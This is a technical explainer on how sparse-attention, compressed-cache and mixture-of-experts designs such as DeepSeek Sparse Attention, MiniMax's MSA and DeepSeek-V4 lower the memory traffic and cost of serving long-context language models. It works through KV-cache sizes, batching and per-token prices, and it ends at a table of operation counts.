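# Sparse-attention and hybrid language models: how they lower serving costs and prices, and what cheap capable models mean for diffusion and monitoring

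## What it costs to serve a token

Sparse-attention and hybrid language models are large language models that use less computation to draw on the text they have already processed. Most earlier models use full attention, which compares every new piece of text with everything that came before it. The newer designs use only a selected part of the earlier text, store it in compressed form, or condense most of it into a fixed-size memory. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced the spread of these designs through 59 releases from 14 model families. Their main attraction is that long documents and long working sessions cost less to process.

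Many of these models are open-weight: anyone can download the weights (the numbers set during training) and run the model. A host is a company that runs a model on its own or rented chips and sells access to it, and several hosts often compete to sell the same open-weight model. The best open-weight models are also frontier-adjacent, meaning they perform about as well as the best closed models did some months earlier. In May 2026 the leading open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI.

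A developer pays to train a model once but pays to serve it at every use. Having more users does not lower the serving cost per use, as Epoch AI notes in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Most of the serving cost depends on how much arithmetic a chip must do and how many bytes it must move.

### Tokens and attention

Language models process text as tokens, units that average about three-quarters of an English word. *KV Cache Sizing*, a guide from the storage vendor MinIO, equates a 64K-token prompt with a 200-page book. To write, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

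The model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part that mixes information between tokens and a feedforward part that then processes each token separately. For attention, the layer multiplies each token's internal representation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The query encodes what to look for in the earlier text, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the content to pass on. The layer scores the current token's query against the key of every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. It does this in parallel in many separate "heads", each with its own vectors of typically 128 numbers.

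### Prefill and decode

Serving a request has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons per head, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs about five billion.

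This quadratic growth matters less for short prompts, because the model also has to multiply every token by its weights, and that work grows only in proportion to length. For each token, Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, counts two operations per parameter for the weights, plus 4 × layers × query heads × head dimension × context length for attention. By this count, in a model with 70 billion parameters, 60 layers and 64 query heads of dimension 128, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights for a token about 71,000 positions into the prompt. Attention makes up half the arithmetic for the whole prompt when the prompt is about 142,000 tokens long. Chat messages are far shorter than that, but an agent working through a large code base can easily reach that length.

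In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change from step to step, so the server stores them in the KV cache to avoid processing the entire text again for every new token. Each step then computes the query, key and value of one token and reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens.

Prefill mainly strains the chip's arithmetic units, while decode strains its memory bandwidth. An AI chip keeps weights and cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and must move them to its arithmetic units to use them. Nvidia's H100, a common serving chip, has 80 GB of HBM, can read 3.35 terabytes a second, and can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. By Singh's figures, it can do roughly 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy because the chip reads each weight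 once and applies it to thousands of prompt tokens. Decode for a single user does only about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time, waiting for data from memory.

Hosts get around this by batching. The server runs one decode step for many users together, so it reads the weights once and spreads that cost across everyone's next token. The textbook chapter *All About Transformer Inference*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that each user has a separate KV cache, so a bigger batch means more caches to store and read. Batching therefore doesn't reduce the cost of each user's context.

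### The size of the cache

For standard attention, the cache takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and "KV heads" counts the heads that have keys and values of their own. A model with 60 layers, 8 KV heads, dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number stores 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes for every token. A session of 131,072 tokens then needs exactly 30 GiB, or 32.2 GB in the decimal units that chip makers use.

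An H100 server usually has eight GPUs with 640 GB of HBM in total, and it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model above take up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, which leaves 500 GB for sessions. That is enough for 15 sessions of 131,072 tokens or 248 sessions of 8,192 tokens.

Those numbers already assume grouped-query attention (GQA), an older way to save memory in which each group of query heads shares one key-value head. In the original form of attention, every query head has its own key and value head, so the example model, with 64 query heads, would need eight times the memory, or 240 GiB for a single long session. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, tested the method by converting an existing Google model, T5-XXL. They averaged its key and value heads within each group, then trained the model for a further 5% of its original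 pre-training. With 8 groups, inference time per sample dropped from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, and the average score across summarization, translation and question-answering tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Sharing a single key-value head among all the query heads cut the time slightly more, to 0.24 seconds, but lowered the score to 46.6. The researchers did not test decoder-only models, the type that now dominates, but expected GQA to do at least as well there. The Llama 3 models and many others adopted it.

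How much memory a model saves depends on design choices that can't be inferred from its parameter count. *KV-LTM* (2026) lists a key-value cache of 131,072 bytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B and 57,344 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of nearly the same size.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, shrinks the cache further. Instead of keys and values, the model stores one short "latent" vector per token and layer, from which it can derive the keys and values of all heads. DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 numbers for this vector and 64 more that encode the token's position. At 2 bytes each, that makes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 65,536 for the same model with ungrouped heads, a 57-fold reduction according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). For the whole model, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*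 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70 KB per token, compared with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama-3.1 405B, which both use GQA.

MLA shrinks the cache but requires more arithmetic. During decode, the model computes attention directly on the latent vectors, which are longer than ordinary keys (512 numbers against 128), so the attention arithmetic roughly quadruples. Erdil (2025) concludes in *Inference economics of language models* that MLA models are unusual in that arithmetic, not memory traffic, tends to limit them at long context. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile because decode leaves so much arithmetic capacity idle, but long context still adds to serving costs even when the cache is small.

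### Bytes read per generated token

With the cache size in hand, the memory traffic of decode fits in one expression. If W is the number of bytes of weights the chips read per step, B the number of users in the batch, c the cache bytes per token and L the context length, then each generated token costs about

W/B + cL

bytes of reading. The newer attention designs lower c, or cut the part of L that a step actually reads. The table works the expression out for the example model, with W = 140 GB and c = 245,760 bytes. The batches of 248, 62 and 15 are the largest that fit on the eight H100s.

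| Context (tokens) | Users in batch | Weights, W/B (GB) | Cache, cL (GB) | Cache share of reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 1 | 140 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 8,192 | 16 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 19% |
| 8,192 | 248 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 32,768 | 62 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 78% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 140 | 32.2 | 19% |
| 131,072 | 15 | 9.3 | 32.2 | 78% |

For a lone user, the weights account for most of the traffic even at 131,072 tokens, which is why people who run models at home mostly worry about parameter counts. A busy host fills its memory with as many sessions as it can, so the cache makes up nearly four-fifths of the traffic at any context length. Singh calculates that for Llama-3-70B, the weights and cache generate equal traffic at a context length of 427,200 tokens for one user, 13,400 for a batch of 32, and about 1,700 for a batch of 256.

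These figures are calculated from specification sheets, but measurements show the same pattern. In *SnowballCost*, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four Nvidia A800s and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 64. Total throughput rose 42-fold with outputs of 2,000 tokens but only 22.5-fold with outputs of 32,000 tokens, because each request had to reread a long cache that no other request could share. Their version of the cost model, calibrated on outputs of 131,000 and 262,000 tokens, predicted the time for a million-token output to within 4.3%.

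A smaller cache increases throughput because each step reads less data and more users fit in memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for Llama 2-13B with 8,192-token contexts on eight Google TPU chips, which together hold 128 GiB. With the original cache, a batch of 8 fits but a batch of 16 is slightly too large, so throughput is at most 659 tokens a second. If the cache were one-fifth the size, a batch of 64 would fit and the maximum would rise to 3,757 tokens a second, 5.7 times as high.

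Speculative decoding can yield more than one token per round of memory reads. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold in decoding at a fixed batch size. The technique applies to both old and new attention designs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large open-weight models now use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feedforward layer is made up of many blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The weights used for one token are called the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion, of which 32 billion are active.

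The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes, but the host must keep every expert in HBM because any of them may be needed next. Memory traffic falls between what the active parameters alone and the full model would require, depending on batch size. If each token uses one expert in s, and the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, Erdil's formula gives the share of experts used by a batch of B tokens as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B. For a model that uses one expert in 32, a single token uses 3% of the experts, a batch of 8 uses 22%, 32 uses 64%, and 128 uses 98%. Epoch AI likewise finds that the saving in memory traffic on Kimi K2.6 disappears at around 100 users.

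So W in the cost expression is close to the size of the full model for any busy host, which needs a large batch to spread the weight reads over many tokens. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 reads about 37 GB per step for a single user. With 256 users it reads nearly all 671 GB per step, or only 2.6 GB per token. Its compact cache reaches the same 2.6 GB at about 37,000 tokens of context. Beyond that length, each new token requires reading more data from the cache than its share of the weights, even in a model with both a mixture-of-experts design and MLA.

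Hosts with large systems can assemble such batches. Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6, with 4-bit weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack has 13.4 TB of HBM and a combined bandwidth of 576 TB a second, so it can read the entire model in 0.9 milliseconds. For requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, each added user raises throughput until there are about 870 users, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000 tokens in, throughput reaches the limit at about 130 users.

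### From throughput to money

The cost per token is the hourly price of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour. Erdil assumes a rent of $2 an hour for an H100, so the eight-chip server costs $16 an hour. When its memory is full, one decode step has to read almost all 640 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds at the chips' peak bandwidth, and every user receives about 42 tokens a second. Longer contexts leave room for fewer users to share the step, so the cost of each output token rises in proportion to context length. With 248 sessions of 8,192 tokens, the server produces 37 million tokens an hour at $0.43 per million. With 62 sessions of 32,768 tokens the cost is $1.71 per million, and with 15 sessions of 131,072 tokens it is $6.89.

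Real servers fall well short of peak performance. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor with the same architecture, the runs achieved about 65% of the chips' stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth. At 30% of stated bandwidth, the dollar figures above would more than triple, but the ratio between them would stay roughly the same. After this correction, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens a second the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) could have produced at the end of 2025 with a model like Kimi K2.6. It estimated 20 billion for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 500 million for requests with 128,000. Output falls fortyfold when input grows only sixteenfold, partly because the estimate assumes that every request needs a complete prefill, which includes a quadratic term. The estimate is probably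 too pessimistic for agents, which can reuse earlier work.

The cost model accounts for the three different prices that hosts generally charge. Fresh input is text that the host has to prefill. In the running example, prefilling 131,072 tokens takes the server about 4.5 seconds at peak arithmetic speed and costs $0.15 per million tokens, compared with $0.08 per million for an 8,192-token prompt. Output has the highest price because it comes from decode, which costs the host 5 to 45 times as much per token as prefill at the same context lengths.

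Cached input is text that the host has already processed and whose KV cache it still holds, usually because the same user sent it a moment ago. The host skips the prefill for this text and typically charges about a tenth of the fresh-input price. If the host keeps a paused session's 32 GB cache in HBM, it takes up space that a paying session could use. The server can move the cache to ordinary memory instead. Singh puts the speed of that link at about 64 GB a second, so fetching the cache back takes about half a second. This is slower than reading from HBM, but it avoids 4.5 seconds of prefill on eight chips.

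### Why agents mostly pay for rereading

Cached input is the largest item on the bill for coding agents. A coding agent is a program in which the model works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a file editor, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each step is a new call to the model that includes the whole history of the session.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The median step had 119,000 tokens of cached history, 875 tokens of fresh input and 214 tokens of output. At a tenth of the fresh price, the cached tokens cost as much as 11,900 fresh ones, more than thirteen times the step's fresh input. Across all sessions, at list prices, cached input made up 59.5% of spending, fresh input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The developers were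 researchers using two closed products, so other users' shares may well differ, but the general pattern does not seem peculiar to them. In a separate set of Claude Code traces, reported in *CacheWise* (2026), the ratio of input to output was about 21 times that of chatbot traffic, before any cache reuse.

For the host, reusing cached input shifts work from prefill to decode. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) traced agents built on open-weight Gemma and Qwen models. They found that, with effective caching, decode takes up most of the running time and the system depends on keeping caches for long periods. The agent requests in *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) accumulate between 9,000 and 374,000 tokens, and at those lengths the KV cache of GLM-4.7, another open-weight model, would take 3 to 134 GB per request. The model has to reread the cache for every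 output token, yet hosts' output prices do not rise smoothly with context. At most, Feng and colleagues note, they move in tiers. In effect, the charge for cached input helps cover the cost of the extra reading.

Caches also expire. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and most misses came after a person had spent long enough reading, thinking or typing for the provider to discard the stored context. The model then had to prefill that context again, at the fresh-input rate. This repeated prefill processed 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input did. A smaller cache would let a host keep more paused sessions in memory for the same money, so the bytes stored per token affect the bill even when the model isn't generating anything.

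## Sparse attention: reading only selected parts of the context

A model with full attention rereads its whole context for every token it writes, although much of that context gets very little attention weight. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured where the weight falls in a full-attention model from the Chinese company Meituan. On texts of 8,192 tokens, the first few tokens and the most recent ones together received about 83% of the weight. The other 17% is harder to handle because it falls on tokens scattered through the text, one of which may hold the fact the answer depends on.

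Sparse attention tries to find those tokens with little computation, so that the model reads only a subset of the earlier tokens for each new one. Early versions used fixed patterns, such as a sliding window over recent text, that picked the same positions regardless of the text's content. Newer designs learn which tokens to pick. Much of the recent work builds on DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek released in September 2025 in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, and kept in V3.2 that December.

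### How DSA chooses tokens

DSA is the only change that DeepSeek made to the architecture of its previous model, V3.1-Terminus, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Each layer gains an indexer, a small scoring network that runs before the main attention. For the current token t and every earlier token s, it computes

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

where j runs over the indexer's heads. The current token has a query vector q and a weight w for each head. Each earlier token has a single key vector k, which all the heads share. The dot product q · k is large when query and key match, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a head with a mismatch adds nothing to the score. The weight w sets how much each head counts for this particular token. DeepSeek chose ReLU for speed, and the indexer can also work with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the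 usual 16-bit ones.

The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and computes ordinary attention over only those. In MLA, all heads read the same latent vectors, so they share one list and the layer fetches the selected vectors once for all of them. The indexer makes a new list for every token in every layer, so the model can skip a passage at one step and read it at the next.

### Converting a trained model

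DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing to train a V3.1-Terminus checkpoint, which could already handle 128K tokens, to work with the indexer. The indexer either selects a token or leaves it out. This all-or-nothing choice has no gradient, so the usual training signal, the error in predicting the next token, cannot be used to improve the indexer. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to imitate the main attention.

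During a short warm-up, the model kept using full attention, and DeepSeek trained only the indexer. For each token, the training code summed the main attention's weights across all heads and normalized the result into a probability distribution over the earlier tokens. It then adjusted the indexer so that the indexer's scores, also converted to probabilities, moved closer to that distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The warm-up took 1,000 steps of 16 sequences each, or 2.1 billion tokens in total.

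DeepSeek then switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps of 480 sequences each, a total of 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned solely from next-token prediction and adapted to seeing only part of its context. The indexer still learned solely by matching the main attention, now over just the tokens it had selected.

Conversion also seems to work with less extra training than nearly a trillion tokens. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, into a DSA model in 5,000 training steps. They found that the result closely matched that of the full procedure.

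### What the selection saves

The table shows the work one layer does when DeepSeek-V3.2 generates one token at a context of 131,072 tokens. The model has 128 attention heads, and its indexer has 64 heads with vectors of 128 numbers. For the indexer's arithmetic, the table uses the formula in *MLIPS* (2026): 2 × heads × dimension × queries × candidates. It assumes one byte per number for the indexer's keys and two for the latent vectors.

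| Per layer | Full attention | DSA indexer | DSA main attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier tokens read | 131,072 | 131,072 | 2,048 |
| Operations (billions) | 36.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Cache read (MB) | 151 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Cache stored (MB) | 151 | 17 | 151 |

The main attention reads 64 times fewer tokens and does 64 times less arithmetic. The indexer still scans every earlier token, doing one-seventeenth of the arithmetic of full attention for each. Total arithmetic therefore falls only about 13-fold, and the indexer accounts for nearly four-fifths of what remains. As contexts grow, the saving can approach 17-fold but never exceed it. In prefill, the work still grows with the square of the prompt's length, because every prompt token needs its own scan.

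Memory traffic falls about eightfold, from 151 MB to 19 MB per layer, but stored data grows by 11% because the server keeps the indexer's keys in addition to the full cache. The server can't discard the tokens that a step skips, because their importance may change as the text goes on and deletion is irreversible (Gao, Wei and colleagues, *HySparse*, 2026).

For a host, DSA therefore makes each decode step faster but doesn't let more users share it. In a batch of 256 sessions at this context length, on a system that keeps one byte per weight, full attention requires reading 2.6 GB of weights and 9.2 GB of cache for each generated token. DSA cuts the cache reading to 1.2 GB, which reduces the total by about two-thirds. But the 256 sessions still need 2.6 TB of HBM for their caches, about four times as much as the weights take up.

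The time saved also depends on how the data are arranged in memory. The selected tokens are scattered, so the chip has to fetch each 1,152-byte vector separately. Zan and colleagues found that DSA's main attention reached only about 4.5% of peak memory bandwidth on Meituan's accelerators. Its decode time per layer was about 0.10 milliseconds at every context length, while the indexer's rose from 0.03 milliseconds at 4K tokens to 0.15 at 128K and 0.93 at a million, where it made up 90% of the layer's attention time. Much of the indexer's time goes into ranking the scores rather than computing them, because ranking runs on slower parts of the chip.

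### Quality compared with full attention

To isolate the effect of sparse attention, DeepSeek aligned the training configurations of V3.2-Exp and V3.1-Terminus and compared the two on 14 benchmarks. V3.2-Exp scored higher on seven, lower on six and the same on one. Its largest loss among the benchmarks scored as percentages was on the HMMT mathematics competition, where it fell from 86.1 to 83.6. On AIME, another mathematics competition, it gained 0.9 points, to 89.3. Neither difference means much, because each contest has 30 problems and a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The declines were also small on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (21.7 to 19.8), and on the code-editing test Aider-Polyglot (76.1 to 74.5).

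Results on agent tasks are more informative, because agents accumulate long contexts, where poor selection should do the most harm. V3.2-Exp did slightly better on five of the six tests with tools. Its score rose from 38.5 to 40.1 on BrowseComp, which requires searching the web for obscure facts, and from 45.0 to 47.9 on the Chinese version. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it fell from 68.4 to 67.8. Outside testers also compared the models on unfamiliar long documents. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across such documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories.

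In this comparison, V3.2-Exp's extra 944 billion tokens of training might have made up for some damage from the sparse attention. Zan and colleagues avoided this problem by training versions of a 69-billion-parameter model on the same schedule. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, full attention averaged 58.50 and DSA 58.60. Neither was consistently better on 11 standard benchmarks. For example, DSA scored 3.8 points higher on AIME 2025 but 3.1 points lower on the coding test HumanEval+. On average, DSA seems to reduce quality little, if at all, at least on tests like these.

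Hosts have to implement the indexer correctly. In November 2025, DeepSeek found that its own demonstration code had fed position information to the indexer in the wrong layout, which could have made the model perform worse.

### Selecting blocks instead of tokens

Choosing whole blocks of neighboring tokens avoids most of the scattered reads. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), both from early 2025, worked this way. NSA ran attention in parallel over compressed summaries of all blocks, the full contents of the best-scoring blocks, and a sliding window of recent text. MoBA averaged the keys in each large block and read the blocks whose average best matched the query. Both scored blocks with the main attention's own queries and keys, while DSA gives its indexer separate ones. Zan and colleagues argue that a block score blurs the differences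 between the tokens inside it, which may have made these methods somewhat less accurate on long-context and reasoning tasks.

The Chinese company MiniMax returned to selecting blocks of tokens in 2026. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's design, called MSA, which it uses in its MiniMax-M3 model.

MSA builds on grouped-query attention (GQA) rather than MLA. The test model has 64 query heads in four groups, and the indexer has one query head per group and a single key per token. For each group, the indexer scores every earlier token, gives each block of 128 tokens the score of its highest-scoring token, and selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. One highly relevant token is therefore enough to bring in its whole block, whereas MoBA's averaging might obscure it. The 16 blocks contain 2,048 tokens, the same number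 as in DSA, but the four groups can read different sets.

At a million tokens, MSA needs 28.4 times less attention arithmetic than GQA. The researchers' formula gives a 16-fold saving at 131,072 tokens and an upper limit of 32-fold. The saving is limited because, as in DSA, the indexer has to scan every token. At a million tokens, the indexer accounts for almost 90% of the remaining arithmetic.

The researchers measured speedups of 14.2-fold for prefill and 7.6-fold for decode at a million tokens on Nvidia H800 chips. They specify only the attention heads for these tests, so the figures probably cover attention alone. A complete model would speed up less, because its feedforward layers take as long as before.

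To test quality, Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model in three versions, each on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used MSA almost from the start, and one switched from full attention to MSA for the last 400 billion tokens. The version that used MSA almost from the start matched or beat full attention on most tests, including RULER, which checks whether a model can find and combine items planted in long text (77.5 against 75.0 at 32K tokens). The converted version was somewhat weaker than full attention on some tests, scoring 57.9 against 61.0 on the coding test HumanEval and 71.4 against 75.0 on reading charts.

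The researchers then trained the converted model further on long texts. At 128K tokens, it scored 72.1 on RULER and 45.9 on HELMET, compared with 72.0 and 46.5 for full attention. Its largest reported loss was 2.1 points, on HELMET's tasks of ranking and using retrieved documents, and the researchers say long-context retrieval still needs work.

### Reusing one selection across layers

In standard DSA, every layer runs its own indexer, and much of that work is redundant. Bai and colleagues found that neighboring layers in their 30-billion-parameter DSA model shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. Their method, IndexCache, keeps the indexer in only some layers. Each of the other layers reuses the list of tokens selected by the nearest earlier layer with an indexer, but still computes its own attention over those tokens.

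With a quarter of the indexers left, prefill of a 200K-token prompt on an Nvidia H100 server took 10.7 seconds, compared with 19.5 for standard DSA, a 1.82-fold speedup. Decode speed for a single request rose 1.48-fold, from 58 to 86 tokens a second. When sessions filled the available cache memory, total throughput rose 1.51-fold. The gains were smaller for short prompts, with a 1.27-fold prefill speedup at 10K tokens.

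The choice of which layers keep their indexers matters a great deal if the model gets no further training. Keeping every fourth indexer lowered the average on five long-context benchmarks from 50.2 to 43.0. Bai and colleagues then searched for a better choice by removing indexers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least harmed the model's predictions on sample text. The average was 49.9 with a quarter of the indexers left and 46.1 with an eighth. Alternatively, developers can train each remaining indexer to imitate the combined attention of all the layers it serves. After such training, keeping every fourth indexer lowered the average by only 0.4 points.

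*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports a separate test on the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 that supports the same conclusion. Keeping a quarter of the indexers without retraining lowered scores on three long-context benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.6 points, within the margin of error. Keeping one in 32, or about two in the whole model, lowered them by 2.7, 8.6 and 29.8 points. Retraining the indexers reduced the 29.8-point loss to 5.2 points.

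Z.ai built the idea into GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, under the name IndexShare. Every four sparse layers share one indexer, and Z.ai trained the model with this sharing on 128K-token sequences. *DoSA* (2026) counts indexers in 21 of the model's 78 layers. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5* repository, IndexShare reduces operations per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens of context. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cautions that this is an estimate of arithmetic, not a measured speedup, and that cache memory does not shrink in proportion.

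Meituan's researchers arrived at the same idea independently but applied it more cautiously, with one indexer serving two layers in their LongCat models. They tested how accurately the models retrieved a particular line from a 128K-token text. With indexers trained for sharing, accuracy was 96% with two layers per indexer and 82% with four. Without that training, accuracy with two layers per indexer was only 70%. Doubling the number of selected tokens didn't restore the accuracy lost with four-layer sharing.

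The disagreement with Bai and colleagues may come from differences between the models. In Meituan's model, neighboring layers shared only 57% of their top tokens, although the researchers measured this on full attention, not on DSA's indexers. The kind of test probably matters too, since an average over several benchmarks can hide a loss in exact retrieval.

As a compromise, *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has each group of four layers share one compressed store of indexer keys, from which each layer makes its own selection. On DeepSeek-V3.2, this cut the indexer's cache by 61.1% and kept accuracy close to that of standard DSA, but each layer still has to do its own scoring.

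### Narrowing the search

LongCat Sparse Attention, the full Meituan design, makes two other changes to DSA. Half of the 2,048-token budget always goes to the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, and the indexer chooses the rest. The tokens in the fixed half are stored together in memory, which speeds up the main attention 1.6-fold in prefill and 1.1- to 1.3-fold in decode. Fixing 75% of the budget would have been faster still, but it clearly reduced retrieval accuracy at 128K tokens.

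For very long prompts, the indexer also searches in two steps. It first scores "pages" of 128 tokens using averaged keys, keeps the best 1,024 pages, and then scores the individual tokens in those pages. Those pages hold 131,072 tokens, so the extra step slows the search unless the context is well beyond that length. The two-step indexer ran at 0.79 times the speed of the ordinary one at 128K tokens, 1.47 times at 256K, and 4.11 times at a million.

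Two steps reduce the quadratic growth in computation but do not remove it, because each token still has to scan all the pages. MSA, NSA and MoBA have the same limitation. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scan with a tree search. The method repeatedly merges neighboring blocks into larger ones, starts the search from the largest, and at each level looks only inside the best candidates. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the context length, so selection for a prompt of N tokens takes on the order of N log N steps instead of N². The paper's models matched an ordinary block-sparse design on commonsense tests and did better on retrieval. Any coarse search can miss a block with one important token, because the block may look unpromising as a whole and later steps cannot recover it once it is dropped.

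The published speedups use different baselines. MSA's are measured against full attention, while those of IndexCache and LongCat are measured against DSA, which already needs much less compute than full attention at long context.

| Design | Baseline | Hardware | Context | Prefill | Decode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA, attention of a 109B model | Full attention (GQA) | H800 | 1M | 14.2× | 7.6× |
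| IndexCache, 30B model, 1/4 of indexers | DSA | H100 | 200K | 1.82× | 1.48× |
| IndexCache, GLM-5 (744B), 1/4 of indexers | DSA | Not stated | Over 100K | At least 1.3× | At least 1.3× |
| LongCat, 69B model | DSA | Unnamed accelerators | Various | 1.42–3.60× | 1.25–1.40× |

LongCat's prefill gain grows with prompt length. Its decode gain peaks at 128K tokens because Meituan splits the cache for longer contexts across several chips, so each chip's indexer has less to scan and there is less work to save.

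## Compressing and sharing the stored context

DSA makes each step read less of the cache, but the server still has to hold all of it. To fit more long sessions into the same HBM, the cache itself has to shrink. One session's cache has a size of

layers that store entries × entries per token × bytes per entry × context length

where an entry is the vector that a layer keeps for later tokens to read. MLA had already reduced the bytes per entry. DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, reduces the entries per token by merging neighboring tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, lets most layers read entries that another layer has stored, and it halves the bytes per entry as well.

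### Merging neighboring tokens

DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, and both accept a million tokens of context. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention that alternate from layer to layer.

Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges tokens at a ratio of 4 to 1, then applies DSA's selection step to the merged entries. The layer computes a vector of 512 numbers for each token, along with 512 scores that set how much the token contributes to each number in the merged entry. A softmax turns the scores of neighboring tokens into weights that sum to one, and the merged entry is the weighted sum of their vectors. Since each number has its own weights, an entry can take one feature mainly from one token and another from its neighbor.

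Each entry draws on eight tokens, the four in its own group and the four before them. A new entry still starts every four tokens, so there are only a quarter as many entries as tokens. The overlap presumably helps with names and phrases that are split across two groups.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap, so a context of 1,048,576 tokens has only 8,192 entries. That is few enough for the layer to attend to all of them, so it has no indexer.

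In both kinds of layer, a single vector serves as key and value for all heads. The model marks a token's position by rotating part of its key through an angle that depends on the position, so the value is rotated too. This would make the layer's output depend on tokens' absolute positions. To correct for this, the layer rotates its output back through the angle of the current position, so that each earlier token's contribution depends only on its distance from the current token.

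Merged entries can't cover the most recent text, because a token must not use information from later tokens. It can attend to a merged entry only after all the tokens in that entry's group have appeared. Without another source, the first 127 tokens of a text would have nothing to attend to in an HCA layer. Every layer therefore also keeps unmerged entries for the latest 128 tokens in a sliding window.

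### One query through both kinds of layer

Suppose V4-Pro has 1,048,576 tokens of context and is generating the next one. In a CSA layer, the cache holds 262,144 merged entries, each with a small indexer key of 128 numbers. The indexer scores all 262,144 keys against the current token and keeps the best 1,024 entries. The main attention reads those and the 128 in the window, for a total of 1,152 vectors. The selected entries represent 4,096 tokens, twice as many as DSA selects in V3.2, but with less detail about each one.

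The next layer uses HCA, and its query attends to all 8,192 merged entries and the 128 in the window. Each merged entry condenses roughly 100 words, so this layer covers the entire context coarsely, while the CSA layer covers a small part in more detail. V4-Flash works the same way, except that its CSA layers select 512 entries and its first two layers use only the window.

DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per generated token as V3.2, and V4-Flash uses 10% as many. The table gives an estimated breakdown of these operations, based on the models' published settings and the counting rules from the earlier sections. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic in the main attention and counts in 8-bit operations, so a 16-bit operation counts as two and a 4-bit operation as half. The totals match DeepSeek's percentages.

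| Billions of operations per generated token | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying by the weights | 74 | 98 | 26 |
| Indexer | 1,048 | 64 | 45 |
| Main attention | 70 | 153 | 47 |
| Total | 1,192 | 316 | 118 |

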